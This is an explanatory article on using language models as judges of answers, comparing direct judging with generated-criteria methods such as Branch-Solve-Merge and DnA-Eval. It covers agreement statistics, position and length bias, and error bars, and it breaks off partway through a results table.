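# Scoring AI answers by generated criteria compared with judging them directly

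## How a language model judges answers, and how its agreement with people is measured

Developers use language models to grade text when they compare chat assistants, pick the best of several candidate answers or supply rewards during training. Researchers call the practice LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model), and the model that does the grading is the judge. In direct judging, the judge reads a question with its answers and returns a verdict or an overall score from a single prompt. In the longer alternative, a language model writes criteria for a good answer, the judge scores the answers on each criterion, and a final step combines the scores into a verdict. Since 2023 researchers have tested whether the longer method brings verdicts closer to those of people, and the results depend a good deal on how they measure closeness.

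A program can mark a multiple-choice test, but it is of little use for grading open-ended answers. For example, one question in MT-Bench, a test set for chat assistants, asks for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) write that a rule-based grader for such questions is extremely challenging to devise, and they reject older metrics that compare an answer's wording with a reference text. People can grade these answers, but this is slow and costs money; the MT-Bench team paid participants $20 for judging 20 questions.

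Teachers have long faced the same choice between holistic marking, which gives an essay one overall grade, and analytic marking, which scores qualities such as argument and style separately. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubrics that language models now use back to this practice.

### Direct judging

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers, and it names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 10, and the answer with the higher score wins any later comparison. Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as the number of systems grows, since 6 systems make 15 pairs and 50 make 1,225. Single-answer grading avoids this problem, but Zheng and colleagues warn that its scores may not reflect subtle differences between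 two answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

Either form can include reasoning before the verdict. The default MT-Bench prompts include an instruction to give a short explanation first and a list of factors to consider, such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. Direct judging therefore often involves both reasoning and general criteria, but it has no separate step that writes criteria for the question at hand.

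Reasoning before giving a verdict does not always help. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, gave GPT-4 the same general rules under two prompts. It picked the right answer 83.7% of the time when it stated only a verdict and 80.2% when it reasoned first. This result is for a 2023 model, and many current judges reason at length by default.

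### The three-step scheme

Call the question q and the two answers A and B.

1. Writing: a model reads q and produces criteria c₁, …, cₖ.
2. Scoring: for each criterion cᵢ, the judge gives scores sᵢ(A) and sᵢ(B).
3. Merging: a rule turns the scores into a verdict. With weights wᵢ, the total for A is S(A) = w₁s₁(A) + … + wₖsₖ(A), and likewise for B. The higher total wins and equal totals make a tie.

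In a plain sum, every weight is 1. In a checklist, each score is 0 or 1, so the plain sum is the number of criteria that an answer meets.

Suppose the criteria for the Hawaii post are relevance, clarity and engagement. Answer A scores 5, 3 and 3, and answer B scores 4, 4 and 4. Adding the scores puts B ahead, 12 to 11. If relevance counts three times, A wins, 21 to 20. The verdict changes only because the scores are merged differently.

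The experiments vary each of these steps. The criteria may be written by a language model, a human expert, or both together, and human-written criteria can be used to judge generated ones. Whoever writes the criteria may see only the question, as in *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023). Seeing the answers too makes it possible to pick out the points on which they differ, but it also lets the answers influence the criteria used to score them.

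Scoring by criteria can take one call to the judge or many. With five criteria and both answer orders, scoring each criterion separately takes ten calls, while direct judging takes two. Any gain might then come from the extra computation rather than the criteria. Two baselines help to distinguish these explanations. Self-consistency repeats the direct judgement as many times as there are criteria and takes the majority verdict. The other baseline uses generated criteria but applies them all in one call. The scores for each criterion can be combined by a sum, a weighted sum or a further prompt in which the judge weighs its own scores.

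### Agreement and chance

Several of the experiments use MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Each question has two turns, an opening prompt and a follow-up. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Six models form 15 pairs, so the ten questions in each category, with two turns each, give 300 answer pairs.

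Agreement here means the probability that two judges, one drawn at random from each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. A judge that guesses at random among "A", "B" and "tie" matches a given label one time in three, or one time in two if ties are excluded.

| Who agrees with whom on MT-Bench | Turn 1, with ties | Turn 1, without ties | Turn 2, with ties | Turn 2, without ties |
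|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 (pairwise, 2023) and a person | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| A person and the human majority | 81% | 90% | 83% | 91% |

Agreement figures that include ties are easy to confuse with figures that leave them out. Zeng and colleagues compare the 63% for MT-Bench with a chance level of 50%, but that figure includes ties, so its chance level is 33%. Their comparison makes the MT-Bench labels look noisier than they are. Leaving out ties also removes many of the close calls. For GPT-4 on the first turn, it cuts the number of votes from 1,343 to 859.

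The GPT-4 row shows only how one model performed in 2023. That result established the approach, because it was the basis for the claim that a strong judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Raw agreement figures of this size are still common. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare (2026)* found agreement with experts between 0.66 and 0.96 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.83.

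### Position bias and the swap rule

Many judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Position bias is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places. It depends on the judge and on how close the answers are in quality. When Zheng and colleagues had judges compare two GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, GPT-4 kept its verdict after the swap in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. When one answer came from GPT-3.5 and the other from the much weaker LLaMA-13B, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 98.8% of cases.

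The usual remedy for position bias is the swap rule. The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders and counts the result as a tie if its verdict changes.

This rule limits how high agreement can be. Suppose that 50 of a judge's 100 verdicts flip, so the rule records them as ties, and that people call only 20 of the 100 pairs ties. At best, all 20 human ties are among the judge's 50, and the other 30 are mismatches because people chose a winner. If the 50 stable verdicts all match people's choices, the judge agrees with people on 70 of the 100 pairs, or 70%. In general, when the share of flips f exceeds the share of human ties t, agreement is at most 1 − (f − t).

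Saha and colleagues found a flip rate of this size when LLaMA-2-70B judged the MT-Bench writing questions directly. It changed its verdict on 51.66% of pairs when the answers were swapped. For a judge like that, a method that only makes the verdicts more consistent can raise agreement substantially, even if the judge becomes no better at telling good writing from bad in either order. A gain in agreement should therefore be read alongside the change in position bias.

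### Length bias

Judges may also prefer longer answers. Zheng and colleagues tested this by adding to each of 23 answers a reworded copy of the list it contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%.

Saha and colleagues measure length bias on ordinary answers, as the share of cases in which people prefer the shorter answer and the judge does not. Their percentages are consistent with counting only the pairs where people prefer the shorter answer, rather than all pairs. A tie from the judge counts as a failure to prefer the shorter answer. Under the swap rule, every verdict that flips when the answers change places becomes a tie, so an inconsistent judge will show a high length bias even if length doesn't affect its verdicts. Fewer flipped verdicts can therefore lower both the position bias and length bias figures.

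### Kappa and rank correlation

Raw agreement looks high whenever one label dominates, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label, then κ = (p − e)/(1 − e). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more than they would by chance.

In *EUDAIMONIA (2026)*, a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, the judge matched human annotators on 86.7% of yes-or-no labels, with a kappa of 0.71. Pairs of humans agreed on 88.9%, with a kappa of 0.76. Both results imply chance agreement of about 54%. When one label is rare, chance agreement is higher, and kappa can be low even if raters usually agree. For example, if two raters each mark 95 of 100 items "no violation", chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and an observed agreement of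 92% yields a kappa of only 0.16. Violations were rare in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR (2026)*, which looks for coding agents that overstep their limits, and several judges had kappas near or below zero despite high raw agreement.

When people score answers instead of choosing a winner, researchers often report Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each score with its rank and measures how closely the two orders match, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. It doesn't measure whether the scores themselves match. A judge that rates every answer one point above the human score has a rank correlation of 1, even though its scores never match the human's. This difference doesn't affect how systems are ranked, but it can change whether an answer passes a fixed mark.

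### Why human disagreement limits the judge

Suppose three people compare two answers, and two vote for A and one for B. Only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees, so the agreement rate among people is one third. A judge that votes for A agrees with two of the three people, so it scores twice as high just by siding with the majority. No single verdict can score above two thirds in this case. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat the agreement between a person and the human majority, which was 81% on the first turn with ties included, as the upper bound for any judge. GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, but this does not show that it judged better than a person.

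For a fairer comparison, He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, give a human the same advantage by comparing one held-out rater at a time with the median of the others. In one of their data sets, six people rated how well a programmer's note explains the reason for a change to the code. The measure was Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle graded scores and several raters. GPT-4 agreed with the people's median at 0.75, higher than people's agreement with one another (0.69) but lower than the held-out human's agreement with the median of the others (0.78). The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each fell significantly below the held-out human on all nine whole-benchmark comparisons. All nine concern software, so the results may not carry over to essays or advice.

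Correlations also have a ceiling, because ratings contain noise that no judge could predict. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) gives a way to estimate it. For an average of several ratings, the ceiling is the square root of the average's reliability. Reliability here is the correlation between the panel's average ratings and those of a second, similar panel. A reliability of 0.79 limits the correlation to about 0.89.

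The choice of human raters can matter more than either correction. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at above 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. Agreement also depends on the quality being rated. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges reached 88% of the human–human correlation on task quality, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective rubrics.

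### Preference labels and correctness labels

The MT-Bench labels all record which answer people preferred, and people can prefer a wrong answer. Other test sets use an objective standard. Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often in a more engaging tone. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of these labels.

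*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether judges can recognise factual and logical correctness. The researchers took hard questions with known solutions, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. The 350 pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Because the same model wrote both answers in a pair, style does little to help a judge pick the correct one. Correctness is determined by the known solutions, so disagreement among people doesn't limit the score, and a perfect judge would score 100%.

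The swap rule also changes: because one answer is always right, a verdict that flips counts as an error instead of a tie. A judge that guessed at random would score 25%, because it would have to guess correctly in both orders. The judge in the earlier example, which flipped 50 verdicts in 100, could score at most 50% under this rule, compared with 70% before.

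## Branch-Solve-Merge: criteria, separate scores and a sum

Before Branch-Solve-Merge, people usually chose the criteria that a judge applied. In *G-Eval*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. People chose and defined these four qualities, and GPT-4 wrote the steps for checking each one, such as finding the article's main points and comparing the summary with them. A judge that returns only whole numbers produces many ties, so G-Eval's final score is the sum of p(s) × s over the five ratings, where p(s) is the probability that the judge gives the rating s. GPT-4 did not provide these probabilities at the time, so the researchers estimated them from 20 sampled ratings.

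The generated steps added little. Liu and colleagues report an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tried the steps again with GPT-3.5. On summaries, the steps improved the correlation for three qualities and worsened it for fluency. On chat replies, they worsened the correlation for whether a reply rests on the facts supplied and made no significant difference for the other three qualities. Chiang and Lee were not surprised, since the steps often just paraphrased the criteria. Asking for an explanation helped more. For the coherence of summaries, the correlation was 0.34 when GPT-3.5 gave only a score, 0.56 when it explained the score afterwards and 0.64 when it analysed the summary first.

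Branch-Solve-Merge also lets the model choose the criteria. Saha and colleagues at UNC Chapel Hill and Meta argue that nobody can design an evaluation plan by hand for every question a user might ask. For example, a travel post should be relevant and clear, while a program needs correct and readable code. They call writing the criteria "branch", scoring each one "solve", and combining the scores "merge".

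### The prompts

The branch prompt contains the user's question and an instruction to list up to five factors for comparing two answers, with helpfulness, relevance and accuracy as examples. The model names each factor and briefly describes how to assess it. For the Hawaii question, the description of "relevance" refers to the must-see attractions that the user asked for.

The prompt doesn't include the answers, so the list depends only on the question. All modules use greedy decoding, meaning the model always takes the most probable next word, so the same question should always produce the same list. The 15 pairs of answers to an MT-Bench question then share one list, and a category with ten questions and two turns has only 20 lists.

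Saha and colleagues report almost no overlap between the names of criteria for writing and for coding, but accuracy and completeness are among the most frequent names for both. Most of what is specific to a question is in the criteria's descriptions. "Correctness", for example, comes up for nearly every coding question, each time with a description that fits the problem.

The solve prompt shows the judge the question, both answers and one criterion, with an instruction to ignore everything else. The judge writes a score from 1 to 5 for answer A on the first line and one for answer B on the second. Any explanation comes after the scores, so it can't influence them. Chiang and Lee nevertheless found that GPT-3.5 gave better ratings when asked to explain them afterward.

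For the second turn of a conversation, the branch prompt and the solve template both include the user's two questions, but the solve template includes only the assistants' answers to the second. One writing question in MT-Bench asks the assistant to rewrite its earlier post about Hawaii so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A judge that sees only the rewritten post can check the letters but not whether the post kept its content. Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 struggled to locate an assistant's earlier answer when they split the two turns into separate prompts, so they showed it the whole conversation.

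Saha and colleagues define two ways of merging. One prompts the judge again with all the criteria, scores and explanations, and leaves the weighting to it. The other adds the scores. They write that the sum worked well in practice and use it for all their judging results, but they give no figures for the prompted merge. The published judging results therefore test generated criteria with separate scores added together, without an overall judgment of the two answers.

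The procedure follows the swap rule, so an answer wins only if it has the higher total in both orders. If an answer has the higher total in one order and the totals are equal in the other, the result is also a tie.

### A worked example and the number of calls

Suppose the judge compares two Hawaii posts on five criteria and gives these invented scores.

| Criterion | A shown first: A, B | B shown first: A, B |
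|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4, 4 | 4, 5 |
| Clarity | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Engagement | 4, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Accuracy | 4, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Originality | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Total | 19, 20 | 17, 21 |

This judge is slightly biased towards whichever answer comes first. When B comes first instead of A, B goes from a tie to a lead on relevance, and A loses its lead on accuracy. B has the higher total in both orders, so it wins. If B had scored one point less for originality when A came first, the totals would have been 19 each and the final verdict a tie.

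Adding up scores helps if a judge's errors on the five criteria are independent, because they partly cancel out. The real difference between the answers grows in proportion to the number of criteria, while the typical error in the total grows only with the square root of that number. If the judge also gives the first answer a fixed bonus on every criterion, that bonus grows as fast as the real difference, so the total is as biased as a single score.

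The sum also gives every criterion equal weight. An answer that scores 1 for accuracy can tie with one that scores 5 if it scores one point higher on each of the other four criteria. Weighted merging is meant to fix this weakness.

Scoring five criteria with the answers in both orders takes ten calls, and writing the list of criteria once for each order adds two, for a total of 12, against two for direct judging. Reusing the list for the second order removes one call, and merging the scores with a prompt instead of a sum would add two. When many systems answer the same question, all the comparisons can share one list, so the number of calls per pair approaches ten. Every scoring call includes the question and both answers, so the judge reads about five times as much text as in direct judging. The scoring calls can run at the same time, so the wait need not grow in proportion. Saha and colleagues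 mention this possibility but did not measure it.

### Results on the writing questions

The main test uses the 300 answer pairs for the MT-Bench writing questions. The judge is LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an open-weight model Meta released in 2023. Saha and colleagues compare Branch-Solve-Merge with two forms of direct judging. Direct preference is an ordinary pairwise comparison. With direct scores, the judge rates both answers in one prompt and the higher score wins.

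The Plan-and-Solve baseline comes from work on word problems. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3 to devise a plan and then carry it out, so that it would skip fewer steps. This raised its average accuracy on six arithmetic test sets from 70.4% to 72.9%. When used for judging, the baseline generates criteria but does not score the answer on each one separately.

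Self-consistency also began as a method for reasoning problems. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposes the majority vote on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree with one another more often than faulty ones. Saha and colleagues take the majority separately for each order of the answers. With five criteria, this takes ten calls, about as much computation as Branch-Solve-Merge.

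| Method (LLaMA-2-70B-chat, writing) | Agreement | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Position bias | Calls per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference | 43% | 53% | 34% | 51.66% | 2 |
| Direct scores | 45% | 56% | 34% | 30.00% | 2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 43% | 43% | 43% | 43.00% | 2 to 4 |
| Self-consistency | 52% | 57% | 47% | 35.66% | 10 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | 55% | 60% | 50% | 17.33% | 12 |

Branch-Solve-Merge agrees with people most often and has by far the lowest position bias. Its agreement is 12 points higher than that of direct preference, but self-consistency achieves 9 of those points without generated criteria. The criteria and the way the judge applies them therefore account for at most 3 points.

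Plan-and-Solve, which has the judge write criteria and apply them all at once, does no better overall than direct preference. It lost 10 points on opening questions and gained 9 on follow-ups. Follow-up questions often set a condition that the answer must meet, and a written list of criteria may keep the judge from overlooking it. In an example from Saha and colleagues, the first criterion for a follow-up is adherence to instructions.

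Branch-Solve-Merge differs from Plan-and-Solve in both its separate scoring and the number of calls it uses, so either or both could explain the 12 points between them. The self-consistency result suggests that extra calls matter a good deal for this judge. Later experiments test separate calls more directly.

The researchers didn't try scoring a fixed list of criteria, such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, clarity and depth, in five separate calls. If that had also reached 55%, writing criteria for each question would have added nothing. Without this test, we can't tell how much of the result came from writing new criteria and how much came from scoring criteria one by one.

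The size of the gain also depends on how the researchers count human votes. LMSYS (2023), the group behind MT-Bench, released about 3,300 votes on the 2,400 pairs of answers to its 80 questions, or about 1.4 votes per pair. In their main results, Saha and colleagues compare the judge with each vote separately. When they used the majority vote for each pair instead, direct judging with LLaMA-2-70B-chat rose to 48% and Branch-Solve-Merge fell to 53%. This cut the gain from 12 points to 5. On opening questions, the gain was only one point, from 58% to 59%. If split votes count as ties, that could partly explain the smaller gain, because an inconsistent judge produces many ties and would match more of the labels.

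Length bias, like position bias, was lower with Branch-Solve-Merge. People preferred the shorter answer in what appear to be 133 of the 300 writing pairs. Direct preference failed to choose it in 54.88% of those cases and Branch-Solve-Merge in 39.09%. Saha and colleagues suggest that length can dominate an overall verdict but is at most one of several criteria in their method. The fall in flipped verdicts would also lower the measured length bias.

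### Other judges

Saha and colleagues repeated the comparison with direct preference on the writing questions using three more judges, including Vicuna-33B, an open chat model from 2023.

| Judge | Agreement, direct → Branch-Solve-Merge | Position bias, direct → Branch-Solve-Merge |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 39% → 41% | 62.33% → 48.33% |
| Vicuna-33B | 51% → 56% | 30.66% → 20.00% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 43% → 55% | 51.66% → 17.33% |
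| GPT-4 | 59% → 62% | 17.33% → 17.00% |

LLaMA-2-70B-chat gained the most and had the most room for improvement among the larger models. It did worse than Vicuna-33B, a model less than half its size, when judging directly, but the two did almost equally well with Branch-Solve-Merge. The weakest judge, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, barely improved and still changed its verdict on nearly half the pairs. A model needs some ability to judge a single criterion before adding up its scores can help.

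For GPT-4, agreement rose by 3 points while position bias stayed the same. The gain is very small, but it can't come from fewer verdicts flipping with answer order, so it is the clearest sign in the writing results that criteria might improve the verdicts themselves. With majority-vote labels, agreement rose by 2 points overall, with a gain of 4 on opening questions and a loss of 1 on follow-ups. The published GPT-4 figures may contain a copying error. Its position bias and length bias under direct judging, 17.33% and 39.09%, are identical to those of LLaMA-2-70B-chat with Branch-Solve-Merge, though this could be a coincidence.

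Saha and colleagues also looked at the pairs in which GPT-4 had written one of the answers, to see whether the method helps a model judge its own work. Agreement with people rose from 51% to 54%, much as it did for all pairs. They describe this as a reduction in self-enhancement bias, a model's preference for its own answers, but concede that the measure doesn't isolate that preference. A judge could agree with people more often on these pairs and still favour its own answers.

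All of these judges date from 2023 and gave short verdicts with little or no reasoning beforehand. LLaMA-2-70B-chat changed its verdict on half of the writing pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. A method that mainly makes an inconsistent judge more consistent has less to offer a current model that reasons at length and rarely changes its verdict after a swap.

### Other kinds of question

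The abstract of *Branch-Solve-Merge* reports that agreement improved by up to 26%. This figure is the gain in percentage points on STEM questions, where LLaMA-2-70B-chat rose from 46% to 72%. The gains in other categories were smaller.

| Category (LLaMA-2-70B-chat) | Agreement, direct → Branch-Solve-Merge | Position bias, direct → Branch-Solve-Merge | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 46% → 72% | 59.33% → 10.33% | 72% |
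| Humanities | 46% → 67% | 59.00% → 18.00% | 73% |
| Extraction | 40% → 55% | 70.66% → 31.33% | 71% |
| Roleplay | 55% → 61% | 29.66% → 11.00% | 64% |
| Coding, with reference answers | 47% → 61% | 52.33% → 25.66% | 61% |
| Mathematics, with reference answers | 52% → 64% | 45.66% → 17.66% | 62% |
| Reasoning, with reference answers | 47% → 57% | 38.00% → 20.33% | 64% |

None of these categories has a self-consistency or Plan-and-Solve baseline. On the writing questions, repeating the direct judgement recovered three quarters of the gain, and it might have done as much for STEM. The 26 points are therefore the combined effect of criteria, separate scoring and extra computation. The overall extraction result of 55% is also doubtful, because Branch-Solve-Merge scored 55% and 44% on the two turns, which average about 50% if each turn has equal weight.

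For coding, mathematics and reasoning, the judge also saw an answer that GPT-4 had written in advance. Zheng and colleagues had found that this helps with mathematics. When GPT-4 graded answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution it had written separately. Saha and colleagues gave the reference answers to the direct judge too, so the comparison between methods is fair. LLaMA-2-70B-chat matched or beat GPT-4 on coding and mathematics, but this is less impressive than it looks because it was given GPT-4's solutions.

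Without reference answers, Branch-Solve-Merge raised agreement on reasoning questions only from 46% to 48% in a random sample of 100 pairs, although position bias fell from 34% to about 24%. A judge that can't solve a problem can't determine which answer is correct, even when "correctness" is one of its criteria. When the judge has a solution to compare with, separate scoring seems to help it use that solution. The two reasoning tests used different samples, so the difference between their gains, 2 points and 10 points, is only suggestive.

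### How many criteria, and which scale

Saha and colleagues varied the maximum number of criteria on 100 of the writing pairs, again with LLaMA-2-70B-chat.

| Maximum number of criteria | Agreement | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 19% |
| 4 | 53% | 19% |
| 5 | 52% | 12% |

Branch-Solve-Merge reports that agreement peaks at four criteria and then levels off. With 100 pairs, though, differences of one to three points mean very little, and the figures are just as consistent with the number of criteria having no effect on agreement. Position bias does fall, from 22% to 12%, as expected when the total includes more scores. Going from two criteria to five raises the number of model calls from six to 12.

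The scoring scale made little difference. On the same 100 pairs, a 1–5 scale gave 52% agreement and 12% position bias, while a 1–10 scale gave 50% and 18%. A wider scale gives the judge more room to shift a score by a point when the answers swap places.

In another test on the writing questions, the judge scored each criterion five times and used the average. With five criteria and both answer orders, this takes about 50 scoring calls for each pair of answers. Position bias fell by 2 points, to 15.33%, but agreement with people stayed at 55%.

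### Better verdicts or fewer ties

Some of these gains could come from consistency alone under the swap rule. A short calculation gives a rough idea of how much.

Let t be the share of human votes that are ties. When the judge's verdict flips, the resulting tie matches a human vote with probability t. Now suppose that the judge picks a winner at random and sticks to it in both orders. It then matches a human vote with probability (1 − t)/2. The expected gain for each such pair is

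(1 − t)/2 − t = (1 − 3t)/2.

If people call 20% of pairs ties, this is 0.2. Removing 10 flips from every 100 pairs would then raise agreement by 2 points, even if the judge picked all 10 winners at random.

| Comparison | Fall in position bias | Gain expected from coin tosses | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: direct preference to direct scores | 21.7 points | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Writing: direct preference to self-consistency | 16.0 points | 3.2 points | 9 points |
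| Writing: self-consistency to Branch-Solve-Merge | 18.3 points | 3.7 points | 3 points |
| STEM: direct preference to Branch-Solve-Merge | 49.0 points | 9.8 points | 26 points |

On the writing questions, self-consistency gained much more than coin tosses would explain, so repeated judgements improved the verdicts. Moving from self-consistency to Branch-Solve-Merge halved the number of flips and added 3 points, about as much as greater consistency would add without better judgement. The STEM gain is too large to explain this way, so at least some of the new verdicts there must reflect real differences between the answers.

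The 20% is an assumption. Flipped pairs are probably close ones, where people declare ties more often, and the expected gain shrinks as t rises, reaching zero at one third. The calculation also assumes that a judge that stops flipping starts to choose winners, which need not happen. Direct scores removed 22 points of position bias but added only 2 points of agreement, perhaps because a judge that gives both answers a 4 in either order is consistent but still produces a tie.

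Even so, consistency seems to explain much of the difference in agreement gains between categories. For LLaMA-2-70B-chat, agreement generally rose most in the categories where position bias fell most, with a correlation of about 0.9 over all eight. Roleplay had the least position bias under direct judging and the smallest gain in agreement.

### Ten questions per category

The 300 pairs in a category come from only ten questions. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of an agreement rate p over n pairs would be √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.9 percentage points for a rate of 55% over 300 pairs. The standard error of the difference between two methods depends on how often they succeed on the same pairs. If their successes have a correlation of 0.5, it is also about 2.9 points, so a gain of 3 points is roughly one standard error and could easily be chance.

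The pairs aren't independent, however. Each question contributes 30 of them, 15 for each turn, and each answer appears in five. If a judge misunderstands a question, it may get many of that question's pairs wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for such clustered data. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. On two other tests it was 1.1 and 1.9 times as large.

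For clusters of equal size m, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r), where r is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With 30 pairs per question, even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the standard error, to 5.7 points. The 12-point gain on writing questions would then be about two standard errors, and the 3-point gains over self-consistency and for GPT-4 would each be about half of one. The self-consistency figure could also change if the researchers reran the test, because self-consistency relies on random sampling. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing such comparisons, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

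With LLaMA-2-70B-chat, Branch-Solve-Merge beat direct preference in all eight categories, which is stronger evidence than the result in any one category. If the method made no difference and the categories were independent, this would happen by chance once in 256 times. Its lead over self-consistency was measured with one judge on the ten writing questions, so no similar pattern across categories supports it.

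## DnA-Eval: weighting the criteria and doing the arithmetic outside the model

Branch-Solve-Merge gives every criterion equal weight, so creativity counts as much as accuracy even for a mathematics problem. In *DnA-Eval* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the judge proposes a weight for each criterion, and ordinary code adds up the weighted scores. The name is short for decomposition (splitting a judgement into criteria) and aggregation (merging the scores). The researchers borrowed both steps from teachers' marking rubrics.

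### From criteria to a weighted total

Before seeing the answers, the judge reads the question, writes three criteria as short questions about whether an answer is good, and gives each criterion a percentage weight. It then scores both answers on each criterion in a separate call. Li and colleagues chose separate calls to avoid anchoring, where one score influences the next.

Code then computes each answer's weighted total, S(A) = w₁s₁(A) + … + wₖsₖ(A), and compares the two.

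In an example from MT-Bench, the user asks the assistant to play Sheldon from *The Big Bang Theory* and give his opinion of hand dryers, without opening with a phrase like "As Sheldon". Answer 2 opens with exactly those words. When GPT-4 scored the answers directly, it still preferred answer 2, by 9 to 8. These are its weights and scores on six criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
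|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20% | 7 | 8 |
| Helpfulness | 20% | 8 | 7 |
| Relevance | 25% | 10 | 8 |
| Level of detail | 10% | 7 | 8 |
| Creativity | 15% | 7 | 8 |
| Depth | 10% | 8 | 8 |
| Plain sum | | 47 | 47 |
| Weighted total | | 8.05 | 7.80 |

The two answers tie on a plain sum, and the weights put answer 1 ahead. If answer 2 had scored one point higher for depth, a 9, it would have won the plain sum by 48 to 47 but still lost the weighted total by 7.90 to 8.05.

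To see when weights matter, let dᵢ be answer 1's lead on criterion i, and let d̄ be its average lead. If the weights add up to 1, the difference between the totals is

d̄ + (w₁ − 1/k)d₁ + … + (wₖ − 1/k)dₖ.

The first term is the average lead, which is the result with equal weights, and the rest is the correction. The weights reverse a verdict only when the correction is larger in size than the average lead and has the opposite sign. That can't happen if one answer scores at least as well as the other on every criterion.

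A second example from Li and colleagues shows an improvement that doesn't depend on weights. GPT-4 gave two podcast scripts 9 points each when it scored them directly. On separate criteria, it gave them equal scores for everything except level of detail, where the second script led by 9 to 8. Any positive weights would make the second script the winner. (The published totals of 9.6 and 9.8 contain a slip, since the scores and weights give 9.1 and 9.3, but the gap is the same.)

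### Calls and answer order

Li and colleagues count 899 calls for direct judging and 5,375 for DnA-Eval. Their test sets contain 899 pairs, so direct judging must have used only one order for each pair. With GPT-4, direct judging cost $14.77 and DnA-Eval cost $51.36.

Neither a weighted sum nor a plain sum removes a steady bias towards the first answer. The results can't show whether DnA-Eval made verdicts less dependent on answer order, because there was no test with the answers swapped. There is also no self-consistency baseline, so some of the gain could come from making six times as many calls.

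### Four test sets, two with generated criteria

The judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, all released in 2023. Only two of the four test sets required them to write criteria.

- **LLMBar, adversarial part.** These 319 pairs come from Zeng and colleagues, who built them to mislead a judge. In one pair, the instruction is to calculate the surface area of a cube with side 4. The right answer is just "96", while the wrong one explains the general formula at length. The judge writes three criteria for each instruction.
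- **InstruSum.** Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, paired BBC articles with specific requests, such as a history of a gold mine in bullet points. Crowdworkers ranked five summaries for each of 100 requests. Li and colleagues use two of the five, and the judge again writes three criteria.
- **FairEval.** Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, compared answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B to 80 questions. Three of the researchers labelled each pair, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. DnA-Eval uses these four criteria.
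- **MT-Bench.** Li and colleagues sampled 400 single-turn pairs and used six fixed criteria, the ones in the Sheldon example.

FairEval and MT-Bench therefore test separate scoring and weights, but not generated criteria.

### Results with generated criteria

In one baseline, the judge scores the answers directly. In the other, it explains its reasoning before scoring. The last column shows a variant of DnA-Eval in which the judge reads its own criterion scores and then gives each answer an overall score. Where a cell has two figures, the first includes human ties and the second excludes them.

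| Test set and judge | Direct scores | Reasoning first | DnA-Eval | Merged by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, GPT-4 | 70.8% | 75.2% | 77.1% | 75.5% |
| LLMBar, GPT-3.5 | 29.8% | 24.8% | 33.5% | 30.4% |
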